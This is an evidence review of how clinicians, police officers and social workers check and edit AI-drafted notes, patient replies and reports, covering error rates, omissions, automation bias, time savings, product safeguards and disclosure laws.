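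The researchers used a language model to check whether the information doctors added was already in the transcript. It was in 722 of 872 additions (83%), so most additions supplied information that the scribe had left out of the draft. The study did not count the omissions that doctors missed.

The remaining 17% of additions contained information that was not in the transcript. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 consultations from a commercial scribe and estimate that more than 45% of edited notes had at least one change that the software's input did not support. A clinician might have added a new laboratory result, for example, or something a colleague said outside the room.

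The two findings are more consistent than they seem. The Melbourne notes had about 3.5 additions each. If each addition independently had a 17% chance of containing new information, about 48% of notes would have at least one such addition. The comparison is rough because the findings come from different countries and products, but it suggests that clinicians would still have something to add to nearly half of their notes even if the scribe summarised every conversation perfectly.

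### What clinicians change, and why

Guo and colleagues, whose method of marking changes word by word came up earlier, classified 713 edits in 200 notes from 73 Irvine clinicians. An edit could fall into several categories:

| What the edit concerned | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and other orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
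| Social circumstances | 17.8% |
| Name, age or other identifying details | 8.8% |
| Everyday or technical wording | 7.2% |
| Abbreviations | 4.5% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |
| Politeness or empathy | 3.1% |

Most edits therefore changed medical content, but they weren't necessarily corrections. Changing "cramping" to "cramping at night" counts as a symptom edit, though the draft may have been accurate but less detailed. Other edits look more like corrections, such as changing a past hospital stay to an emergency department visit. The researchers had no recordings and did not check whether the draft or the edit was correct. They also sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how often clinicians change a drug or diagnosis across all notes.

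In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the same group interviewed 30 clinicians about why they make these changes. Twenty-six talked about making notes shorter or more professional, 25 about adding detail for their specialty, and 25 about billing and legal requirements. Only 17 talked about correcting inaccuracies. The interviewers showed participants examples of common edits, which probably influenced these numbers. A reason that fewer people mention may also still be the most important.

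The inaccuracies could be serious. In one case, the scribe recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's own. A different draft included a discussion of another patient's chemotherapy orders that took place when a nurse came into the room.

Many of the other reasons for editing have little to do with errors. One neurosurgeon made sure notes stated how many weeks of physical therapy a patient had tried, because insurers require this before approving an operation. Another clinician had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection in case the diagnosis was wrong.

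Several clinicians complained that scribes sometimes state a diagnosis as definite when the clinician said "possibly". Zhou and colleagues looked for this pattern in the Irvine notes by counting hedging words, such as "likely" and "may", in passages that clinicians had revised. Clinicians introduced hedging in 4,803 sections and removed it entirely in 3,135.

The revised passages contained 49% more hedging words, but they were also 43% longer, so hedging was hardly any denser than before. The increase is therefore weaker evidence of added caution than it first appears. Some individual changes are stronger evidence, such as the most common substitution, in which clinicians replaced "likely" with "possibly" 71 times.

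### Replies to patients

Clinicians leave many drafted replies unused. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) studied 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that were never answered. The 19.4% is presumably a share of the answered messages only, since otherwise staff would have used the draft for almost every reply they sent.

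Use of the AI drafts rose from 12% to 20% after the health system refined the AI's instructions. Physicians preferred shorter drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones. Replies also went out 6.76% faster, although staff needed slightly more steps to handle the messages.

Staff didn't use four out of five drafts, but they may have ignored many of these without reading them. The low rate of use therefore doesn't show that staff reviewed the drafts carefully or resisted automation bias.

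When doctors edit AI-drafted answers, they mostly cut. *Editing with AI* (2025) examined 84 corrections that doctors made to AI answers to patients' questions, such as whether cataract surgery involves a needle in the eye. Sixty-three corrections included deletions of unnecessary detail, 43 included additions, 27 included fixes to wrong or ambiguous content, and nine included rewording or reorganisation. One doctor complained of "a maze of information in the AI answers".

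A larger 2026 analysis suggests that editing an AI-drafted reply can take longer than writing one. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, researchers studied 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians, and compared AI drafts with real replies. The drafts were often too long, contained irrelevant or wrong medical details, and failed to ask follow-up questions. Adapting the AI to each physician's writing style reduced the estimated editing by 26%.

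The researchers inferred editing effort from the difference between the AI's reply and a physician's, without timing anyone. But a physician may be willing to send a reply quite unlike the one they would have written, which can be harmless or can let an error through. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug reported constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that the drug might require a change of diet, and a physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. A busier physician might have found nothing false in the draft and sent it.

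Tim Burdick, a physician on the team, reports that colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that a draft would substantially help physicians only if they had to edit less than 30% of it.

### Experience and busy clinics

If clinicians became complacent as they got used to a scribe, one would expect them to edit less over time. The best evidence, from the Swedish clinics, shows almost no change:

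| | First two months of use | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Median editing time, edited notes | 84.0 seconds | 84.5 seconds |
| Notes with no recorded edit | 42.4% | 41.2% |

These figures appear to be averaged across clinicians, which would explain why both shares are higher than the overall 37% and both times are shorter than the overall 93 seconds.

The stable figures are mildly reassuring, but they don't rule out automation bias, mainly because clinicians could spend the same 84 seconds on style while catching fewer errors. Clinicians also had about five hours of training, and Sanmark and colleagues acknowledge that habits may have formed before the measurements began. Some of the researchers worked for the scribe's vendor, although an independent researcher did the statistical analysis.

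AONL's *Study analyzes impact of Providence’s ambient AI* reports that after-hours documentation at Providence, another US health system, fell after clinicians started using a scribe, but not immediately. The researchers hypothesize that clinicians at first checked notes after hours, then spent less time doing so as they got used to the tool. If so, they may have become more efficient or less careful, and the time data cannot show which.

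Editing could also fall because the drafts improve as clinicians learn to say more during visits. Several clinicians at Irvine now describe examination findings aloud, or name the arm that a patient is pointing to, so that the AI scribe can record this information. A study of how editing changes with experience would therefore need to measure errors in the drafts too.

None of these studies compared editing on busy and quiet days, and there appears to be no other field evidence on whether clinicians edit less when they see more patients. It is plausible that they do, given the countdown experiments and the software company whose reviewers commented on a smaller share of changes as volume grew, but neither involved medical notes. Hospitals that use scribes could probably test this with data they already have, by comparing the edits to each note with the number of patients the clinician saw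 that day.

### The time that scribes save

AI scribes save less time than their popularity might suggest. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, JAMA, April 2026) covered 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems, 1,809 of whom received access to a scribe. It compared the changes among clinicians with access to those among clinicians without it over the same period.

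| Outcome | Change linked to having a scribe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation time, per 8 scheduled patient hours | 16.0 minutes less | 13.7 to 18.3 less |
| Total time in the record system, per 8 scheduled patient hours | 13.4 minutes less | 9.1 to 17.7 less |
| Record-system time outside working hours, per 8 scheduled patient hours | 3.1 minutes less | 6.8 less to 0.5 more |
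| Visits per week | 0.49 more | 0.17 to 0.81 more |

Documentation time fell by about 10%. The reduction was larger for primary care clinicians (26.9 minutes) and for those who used the scribe in at least half of their visits (27.3 minutes). Clinicians at four of the five sites chose whether to adopt a scribe, so adopters may have had more to gain than their colleagues.

The Melbourne study gives a higher estimate of 7.1 hours over 248 notes, or 1.7 minutes per note. Akhlaghi and colleagues calculated this from typical typing and reading speeds instead of timing the doctors. They also assumed that without the scribe, doctors would have typed notes of the same length.

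The average saving in the JAMA study, 16 minutes, leaves little time for more careful checking. For a clinician who sees 16 patients in eight hours, it is one minute per patient. The saving already accounts for the checking clinicians do now, so one more minute per note would use it up. At the reading speed assumed in the Melbourne study, 238 words a minute, just rereading a 168-word draft would take 42 seconds.

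## Which errors remain after clinicians have reviewed a draft?

Clinicians seem to remove most unsupported claims from AI drafts, but they miss many wrong details that look plausible, and probably many omissions. Only a few small studies support this.

### How many errors reach the reviewer

The wrist consultation with the abandoned thumb spica comes from *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a census of errors in AI scribes' notes. The researchers ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial products in June and August 2026 and examined the 565 resulting notes. The consultations included recordings of UK doctors with actors as patients, US outpatient encounters, and scenarios the researchers wrote.

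AI models did most of the checking. One model searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 important enough to check. Two models from different companies then compared each of these with the transcript, under instructions to reject it if they reasonably could, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, some of which describe the same error. The main estimate is that they represent about 265 distinct errors.

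At least one of these findings occurred in 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

| Kind of error | Share of findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong detail | 33.5% | The note records a heart tracing as done when the clinic had yet to book it |
| Addition | 29.3% | The note of a telephone call describes a physical examination |
| Missing fact | 23.1% | The clinician tells the patient it looks like gastroenteritis, but the note gives no diagnosis |
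| Misplaced or irrelevant text | 7.4% | The information is under the wrong heading |
| Unclassified | 6.6% | |

Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing which ones the AI models had upheld. A physician who co-wrote the paper agreed with 20 of 21 upheld findings, and an independent clinician agreed with 12 of 12. But the samples also included 13 possible errors that the models had rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 genuine. The models may therefore have rejected many real errors. Or clinicians may tend to agree with any error that someone points out to them, which would make their agreement with the 32 upheld findings weaker evidence that those errors were real.

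Most of the surviving errors looked serious. Under a written rubric, 476 of the 617 graded findings could plausibly have changed a patient's care or safety. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. This error could lead a doctor to withhold the drug during a heart attack. However, the earlier filters had removed most of the trivial errors. An older test, *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025), counted errors more broadly and found much less potential for harm. In that test, 42% of GPT-4's unreviewed summaries contained invented information and 47% left out something relevant, but the errors had an average harm score of 0.57 out of 7.

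### What "one note in three" means

The 31.3% figure depends heavily on how strict the checkers were. Fox and colleagues tested this by checking 1,295 of the possible errors, from 115 notes, under different standards:

| Checker | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error |
|---|---|---|
| Harsher model, told to reject if it reasonably could | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Gentler model, same instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
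| Both models, with a third to settle disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Harsher model, told to check as someone might before signing | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The last instruction asked the model to uphold anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if minor or arguable. By that standard, almost every note needed a correction. People disagree about what counts as an error, so neither 28% nor 97% is the true rate. A hospital comparing two vendors' error rates therefore needs to know how each vendor counted errors.

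The products also worked without patient records. When a name was inaudible or nobody mentioned the patient's sex, they often made up the missing detail. One note called a patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. Scribes connected to a patient's record would be less likely to do this. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%.

The census counted errors in drafts before anyone reviewed them, so it cannot show how many would have remained after a clinician's review. It also had no clinician-written notes for the same consultations, so it does not show that AI scribes make more errors than clinicians do.

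Rates from other studies can look far lower because they count sentences instead of notes. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025), from the scribe company Tortus AI, found invented content in 1.47% of note sentences, according to *For the record*. If those errors were spread at random, about 26% of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one (1 − 0.9853²⁰).

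### Replies to patients with known errors

A 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, separate from their test of scribes, measured how many errors doctors catch in AI-drafted replies to patients. They gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area 18 patient messages, each with a drafted reply to review and edit.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts that contained serious errors. One misspelt a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third failed to treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug, although they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

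In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed, on average, about two thirds of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only one corrected all four drafts.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited each faulty draft and left the error in, which means that edits are not proof that a physician has checked a draft.

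After reviewing the drafts, 90% of the physicians agreed that they were trustworthy and 75% (15 physicians) that they were safe to use. Yet at least 14 of those 15 had sent a patient a faulty reply. Clinicians' own ratings are therefore weak evidence that a drafting tool is safe.

Only five physicians noticed the problem with the reply about the sick child. A doctor could read that draft carefully and find no obviously false sentence, because general advice about stomach viruses may be correct. To catch the error, the doctor had to work out from the parent's message what might be wrong with the child, which is the same work as writing the reply without a draft.

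The study did not include a group of physicians who wrote their own replies, so the AI may not have caused some of the misses. A doctor who didn't know that the vaccination advice had changed might have given the same outdated advice unaided. The sample was also small and the patients weren't real. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, which may have kept the physicians more alert than they would be in a normal clinic. The researchers suggest that the many sound drafts made the physicians less vigilant.

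### Unsupported additions and wrong abbreviations

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a medRxiv preprint from October 2026, describes a trial in a paediatric emergency department that compared how well doctors caught two kinds of error in working documents. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have discharge documents either assembled from standard templates or drafted by an AI running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

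Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing them. They dealt with the two kinds of error very differently:

| Error in the AI draft | Number | Corrected | Left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 (18%) |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviation | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 (73%) |

The numbers are small, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. If we treat the errors as independent, the 95% confidence intervals for the share of errors corrected are about 61% to 93% for additions and 13% to 48% for abbreviations.

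A wrongly expanded abbreviation is probably harder to notice than an unsupported addition because it replaces something that belongs in the document, while an addition gives the reader something unfamiliar to question. For example, "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), and both look normal in a medical document. The scribe census found similar substitutions. In one note, the skin cream Cetraben became cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. In another, the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps became nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug. Participants in the greenhouse-gas experiment also caught far more swapped digits than errors they could recognise only by knowing the rules.

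Alternatively, the clinicians may have noticed some of the wrong abbreviations and left them because they seemed harmless. The final records for doctors contained no discrepancy that was rated as seriously consequential in the trial, with or without AI. Families in both groups understood the information about equally well.

This result is reassuring, but a trial of 58 drafts could easily miss rare harm. By Lijo's formula for a run of correct drafts, finding no serious errors in 58 records is consistent with a true rate of up to 5%. In a department that discharges 10,000 children a year, that rate would mean up to 500 records with serious errors each year.

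### What physicians caught in dictated notes

Physicians were signing notes drafted by software long before AI scribes. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) followed 217 notes from 2016 as software transcribed a physician's dictation, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician reviewed and signed the result. The researchers compared the note at each stage with their own careful transcription of the recording.

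| | Software output | After the transcriptionist | After the physician signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of any kind | 8,161 | 461 | 328 |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 63.6% | 14.7% | 7.8% |

Transcriptionists account for most of the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% that *For the record* cites as evidence that human review works. They removed a net 427 clinically significant errors, and the signing physicians removed 20. Drafts from AI scribes usually don't go through a transcriptionist, so the physicians' results are more relevant here. The physicians removed about half of the clinically significant errors that reached them. They might have removed a larger share if they had reviewed the raw text, because the transcriptionists had presumably already fixed the most obvious mistakes.

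The physicians did concentrate on what mattered. They removed 49% of the clinically significant errors but only about 27% of the others. The published counts also show which kinds of error fell most between the transcriptionist's version and the signed note:

| Kind of error | Before the physician's review | After | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong word | 171 | 99 | 42% |
| Missing word | 174 | 133 | 24% |
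| Added word | 99 | 81 | 18% |

Wrong words were the easiest to catch, perhaps because a misheard word often makes a sentence read oddly. Errors made by AI scribes rarely stand out in this way. Added words fell the least, which seems to conflict with the paediatric trial, but an added word in a dictated note might be a single stray "no", whereas an AI can add an entire claim. Physicians also corrected some parts of the notes much better than others. Errors involving medication fell from 15 to 6, while errors involving the physical examination stayed at 15.

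One error that remained after all three stages involved oxycodone, an opioid painkiller. The physician had dictated that the patient should take it every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back. The signed note was grammatical and had the right drug and dose, but under its instructions the patient would take an opioid around the clock.

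Half of the physicians' reviews came more than 23 hours after the transcription was ready, so the physicians may have forgotten some of what they had said. A clinician who checks an AI scribe's draft straight after the visit has the advantage of a fresher memory. But a physician who dictates has already decided what the note should say, while a clinician who uses a scribe may not see a written account of the visit until they read the AI's draft.

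### Missing facts

The share of errors that were missing facts varied between studies. In Biro's test of scribes, it was 83% for one product and 54% for the other. In the scribe census, it was 23%.

Part of the gap comes from how the studies counted. The AI models in the census upheld 24.6% of possible fabrications but 6.1% of possible omissions. Checking a fabrication meant looking for the statement in the transcript, while checking an omission meant judging whether the missing fact was important enough to belong in the note. The models also didn't count a fact as omitted if it appeared anywhere in the note. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, ten were facts that the note mentioned elsewhere. A clinician might still count an allergy as missing if it was in the patient's history but not in the allergy list.

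The results are closer when studies count affected notes instead of individual errors. In the census, 15.4% of notes had at least one missing fact. In the pilot at the University of California, Davis, physicians reported accidental omissions in 18% of the drafts they assessed. They could report only the omissions they noticed, so the true figure was probably higher.

Other scribes' errors were mostly omissions. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, each of five products omitted, on average, between 13% and 34% of note elements and added or misstated between 1% and 7%.

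There is little direct evidence of how many missing facts clinicians overlook. In the dictation study, physicians restored about a quarter of the missing words that reached them, which suggests that they may overlook many missing facts too. Doctors in the Melbourne emergency department made additions, which shows that they notice some omissions but not what share they notice.

Clinicians who shorten a draft during review can also cut correct facts that the note needs. JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, reports a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians edited AI drafts of discharge notes. Other physicians rated the edited notes at 4.23 out of 5 for completeness and the unedited drafts at 4.34. The difference is small, and some cuts may have made the notes easier to use.

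AI checkers don't yet solve the problem of missing facts. Fox and colleagues report that checkers find more of them when they first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version caught 24.6% of the notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 2.7% of clean notes. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Either would help a busy clinician a little, but would still miss most notes with a missing fact.

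### Errors in notes written without AI

Clinicians also make many omissions and errors when they write notes themselves. *For the record* cites a nursing study in which 50.5% of the patient problems raised in conversation were never recorded. It also reports that, in comparisons with clinicians, AI was less likely to omit information but more likely to include irrelevant or invented details. If so, AI drafts partly replace omissions with additions, which reviewers may find easier to catch.

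Direct comparisons of error rates in AI and human notes are rare. Fox and colleagues cite one by Palm and colleagues, from a scribe vendor, which reported invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' own notes on the same visits. The study measured invented content with a single yes-or-no question. The 20% rate suggests that raters may have counted as invented some things that the physicians knew but nobody had said aloud. Even so, an error rate for AI notes means little without one for human notes, because some of the errors might have occurred anyway.

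Most other comparisons use ratings of quality, and they point in different directions:

- Reddy and colleagues had 30 people rate notes from 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers without knowing which were which. The human notes scored higher on every measure. However, in an earlier study of the same type of rating scale, two ratings of the same note had a correlation of only 0.07, so such scores can depend more on the rater than on the note.
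- Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a study of 1,294 hospital stays. Doctors who did not know the source approved 92% of AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of those that clinicians had written. But Biro's simulation shows that doctors can approve a text with a serious error in it.
- In the South Korean study, edited AI drafts scored higher than notes written by hand for both completeness (4.23 against 4.03) and correctness (4.38 against 4.20). The physicians wrote their own notes first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

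*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) compared all three ways of producing a document in a small randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital. Seventeen physicians prepared discharge summaries and referrals for six simulated eye patients, eight by editing AI drafts and nine by writing from templates. Specialists rated the documents out of 10 without knowing who had produced them.

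| How the document was produced | Discharge summaries | Referrals |
|---|---|---|
| AI draft without review | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Physician without AI | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| AI draft edited by a physician | 7.8 | 8.0 |

Review improved the drafts considerably, and the edited drafts scored higher than documents that physicians wrote alone. In the main analysis, that advantage was statistically significant for referrals but not for summaries. The scores are overall ratings, not error counts, and only one specialist rated each document. The AI was a small model from early 2025, so current models may produce better drafts.

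The physicians who used AI spent about as long on the two documents as colleagues who wrote them without it. They finished each summary about 59 seconds sooner but took about 53 seconds longer on each referral, and neither difference was statistically significant. Their better results may depend on the time they spent, so a clinic that adopts drafting software to save time may not get the same quality.

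## How are AI-drafted police and social-care records reviewed?

Police officers and social workers review AI drafts much as clinicians do, by checking an account of a conversation they took part in. Other people may then use the record to make decisions that are hard to reverse. *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Ferguson, 2025) notes that a police report is often the only official account of an incident. It can affect whether a judge finds grounds for an arrest, whether a suspect waits for trial in jail, and what plea bargain they accept. According to AM 920 The Answer's *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*, the US system relies on plea bargains in more than 95% of cases, so a court may never test the report's claims. Social-care records can also influence what support a disabled adult gets, or whether a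 child stays with their family.

Most of the evidence on how police review AI drafts comes from product documents and public records, although a few experiments have measured behaviour. The evidence on social care comes from interviews.

### How Draft One writes a police report

Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, sells software called Draft One that drafts police reports from body-camera audio. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process. When an officer stops recording, the system uploads and transcribes the audio, and five minutes later the officer can request a draft. The officer chooses the recordings and the length of the draft, then enters the type of incident, the level of any charge and whether there was an arrest. If the department allows it, the officer can also type or dictate extra details before the software writes the draft. The officer then edits the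 text and submits it or copies it into the department's own records system.

The software works from what people said and does not process the video. If an officer saw a knife on a table but nobody mentioned it, the draft will leave it out unless the officer adds it. Axon therefore advises officers to describe aloud what they see and repeat back what people tell them. This should reduce omissions, but officers still have to remember anything they didn't say at the time.

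The software has several safeguards against careless review:

| Safeguard | What the officer must do | Setting | How an officer could pass without checking the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanks | Fill in or delete each bracketed note about missing information | Always on | Delete the blanks |
| Planted errors | Remove absurd sentences | Optional | Skim for anything absurd |
| Minimum editing | Change 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words | Optional, and can be only a recommendation | Move words around |
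| Sign-off | Type their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report | Always on, but the department can reword it | Type their name |
| Blocked incidents | Write the report without AI if it involves a felony or an arrest | On by default, but the department can lift it | Enter a different type of incident, although the log records this |

The blanks mark gaps that the software has detected, so they don't alert officers to wrong statements in the draft. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) presents a similar system that makes officers edit every blank before they can continue. Its designers meant this to minimise automation bias, partly by giving officers a reason to read the rest of the draft. That is plausible, but a hurried officer could jump from one blank to the next without reading the text between them.

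The planted errors are easy to spot. One of Axon's examples is a sentence about an international spy network of highly trained squirrels. Removing it shows that the officer has read that sentence, but real errors are likely to be subtler. For example, a suspect might say "yeah" to show that they are listening, and the draft might report that they agreed with the officer. People who catch obvious errors can still miss subtler ones, as in the greenhouse-gas experiment, so whether an officer catches the planted errors is probably a poor guide to whether they would catch a false confession.

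An officer could satisfy the minimum-editing rule by moving a couple of sentences, because Axon counts moved words as changes and a 10% threshold requires only 40 changed words in a 400-word draft. The rule could also force officers to alter accurate drafts. Physicians in the University of California, Davis, pilot changed 9% of the words in the median note, so a 10% rule would have blocked about half of their notes. Axon also describes a feature that learns a department's style from its finished reports so that drafts need less editing. Officers would then have to find other edits to reach the threshold.

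### What departments switched on and what they kept

In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published an investigation of Draft One based on public records from police departments. EFF did not count how many departments used each safeguard. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida allowed Draft One only for incidents without a criminal charge. For Campbell, California, EFF lists three selected settings: the standard sign-off statement, a footer disclosing the use of AI, and the option to add spoken details. The list does not include planted errors or minimum editing. The police in Frederick, Colorado, had turned off the automatic disclosure.

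Planted errors do not seem to have been popular elsewhere either. In 2024, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) quoted Axon's chief executive as saying the company was getting "not-great feedback" on them from police agencies.

EFF also found that Draft One did not keep its drafts. Once an officer had copied the text into another records system and closed the browser tab, the original was gone, so nobody could check which words came from the AI. An Axon product manager said this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers. Another Axon representative compared Draft One to a word processor, since officers don't have to save every version of a report they type themselves. EFF objected that an AI-drafted report, unlike one an officer types alone, combines the work of two parties.

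*Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* reports that Axon responded to the investigation by pointing to "mandatory human decision-making at crucial points". The software requires officers to make decisions, but without the original draft, a department can't tell whether they corrected anything. Axon also told the Frederick police about a bug that had let officers bypass the safeguards at least three times.

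Axon has since changed some of this. Its 2026 guide describes a report on Draft One use across a whole department, which EFF could not find in 2025, and a setting that keeps the original draft. That setting is off by default and saves only the text from before the officer starts editing, so measuring the edits still requires comparing that text with the final police report.

### Time and quality in controlled studies

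Axon claims that Draft One halves the time needed to write a report, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026). *No Man’s Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial that tested whether it saves time for 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. The researchers assigned 42 officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual, then used computer timestamps to measure how long 755 reports took from opening to submission.

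In the main analysis, reports in the Draft One group took 30 minutes less on average, but a few reports stayed open so long that the 95% confidence interval runs from 107 minutes less to 48 minutes more. An analysis on a logarithmic scale is more informative because it gives extreme times less weight. In that analysis, Draft One reports took about 2% less time, with an interval from 20% less to 20% more, so a halving of the time is well outside the range.

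The timestamps covered the whole report, including the forms that officers fill in for each witness and piece of evidence. Draft One might therefore save time on the narrative without reducing the total much. The trial did not measure how long officers spent reviewing drafts or how many errors they caught.

Officers' impressions were more favourable. In a survey after the trial, 48% of the officers who had used the software reported saving time (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025, *Writing at the speed of hype*). Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it. According to EFF, the deputy chief said that reviewing the drafts had used up some of the time saved in writing them. This is one official's account, but it suggests that officers there did spend time on review.

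Adams and co-authors later tested the quality of reports from a randomised trial. They recruited 92 police supervisors, who averaged almost 22 years' experience of approving reports, to assess 80 reports without knowing which ones involved AI. According to the ACLU, 20 of the reports involved AI.

| Measure | Result for AI-assisted reports |
|---|---|
| Overall quality rating | No significant difference |
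| Accuracy rating | Lower, equivalent to a fall from about the 50th to the 36th percentile |
| Approval by supervisors | About 22%, the same as for other reports |
| Supervisors' ability to identify them | No better than chance |

The lower accuracy rating for AI-assisted reports is a warning sign, but it doesn't measure how many errors the reports contained. The evidence for it is also modest, with a p-value of 0.038. Supervisors rated six qualities, including accuracy, so at least one difference was more likely to reach significance by chance. All six ratings were lower for AI-assisted reports, but a supervisor who dislikes one aspect of a report may mark it down on the others too.

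Supervisors rejected nearly four out of five reports, so they were not approving them automatically. They rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate and less complete, but were no more likely to reject them. A supervisor who was not at the scene may sense that something is missing without being able to say what, so a supervisor's approval can't replace careful checking by the officer.

### When the draft changes the officer's memory

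In Draft One's standard sign-off, officers confirm that the report matches their "recollection of the reported events". This check is useful only if reading the draft hasn't changed what they remember.

In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained false details, and then took memory tests. The false details significantly worsened participants' memory of the incident and changed how they perceived it, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

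The researchers also tested two protections, which were asking people to look actively for errors and showing them body-camera footage. The journal abstract calls these "largely effective", while a conference abstract by the same team, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), says they gave "partial protection". An officer who was at the incident might remember it better than the participants, who had only read about it, but officers may write reports at the end of a long shift, after several similar calls.

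Draft One can display the recording and transcript beside the draft, which makes it easier to check the footage. However, when a department creates a new user role in Axon's system, people in that role can by default generate drafts from transcripts but not view recordings. A department that overlooks this setting could remove one of the protections that worked in the experiment.

### State laws and prosecutors' rules

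California's governor signed Senate Bill 524 in October 2025 (Gov1, *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*). The law requires every page of an AI-assisted police report to name the AI program and include the statement "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence" (LCW, *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports*, 2025).

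ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the other main requirements. The officer must sign to verify that the report is accurate, and the AI draft does not count as the officer's own statement. The department must keep a log of who used the AI and which footage it drew on, and must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report. A California department that uses Draft One therefore can't leave draft retention at its default setting unless it saves the drafts another way.

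These rules make it possible to study how officers review drafts, because a defence lawyer or researcher with the first draft, the final report and the footage could see which errors the officer corrected and which they left. The disclosure also lets departments search for AI-assisted reports. Palm Beach County, which already required a disclosure, found more than 3,000 from a period of about four months. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, which had no such requirement, told EFF that they couldn't produce a list.

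EFF called the California law "a good first step" and urged other states to follow California and Utah. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, went further and refused to accept any police narrative written with AI help. In a memo quoted by EFF, they left open accepting such reports once the technology improves.

### AI transcription in UK social work

In the UK, social workers use AI tools that transcribe their conversations and draft records from them. The charity CARE (2026) reports that 85 local authorities use such tools, citing research published in February 2026 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI and data on society. For this research, the institute interviewed 39 people with experience of the tools. They worked in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, and the interviews ran from spring to autumn 2025, according to the social-care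 advice organisation CASCAIDr (2026).

Almost all the social workers said the tools brought meaningful benefits, according to Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time*. Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* lists the benefits as less time on administration, better relationships with the people they support and a better work-life balance. Some of these would be hard to measure without asking the social workers. The reported time savings need more caution, because many officers in Manchester also reported savings that did not appear in the timestamps.

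CARE reports that the interviews also revealed serious errors, in some cases false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records. A social worker who was at the visit might recognise such a warning as wrong, but a colleague who reads the file a year later has no memory of the visit to compare it with. Interviews can show that these errors happen, but not how often, or how many social workers catch before saving the record.

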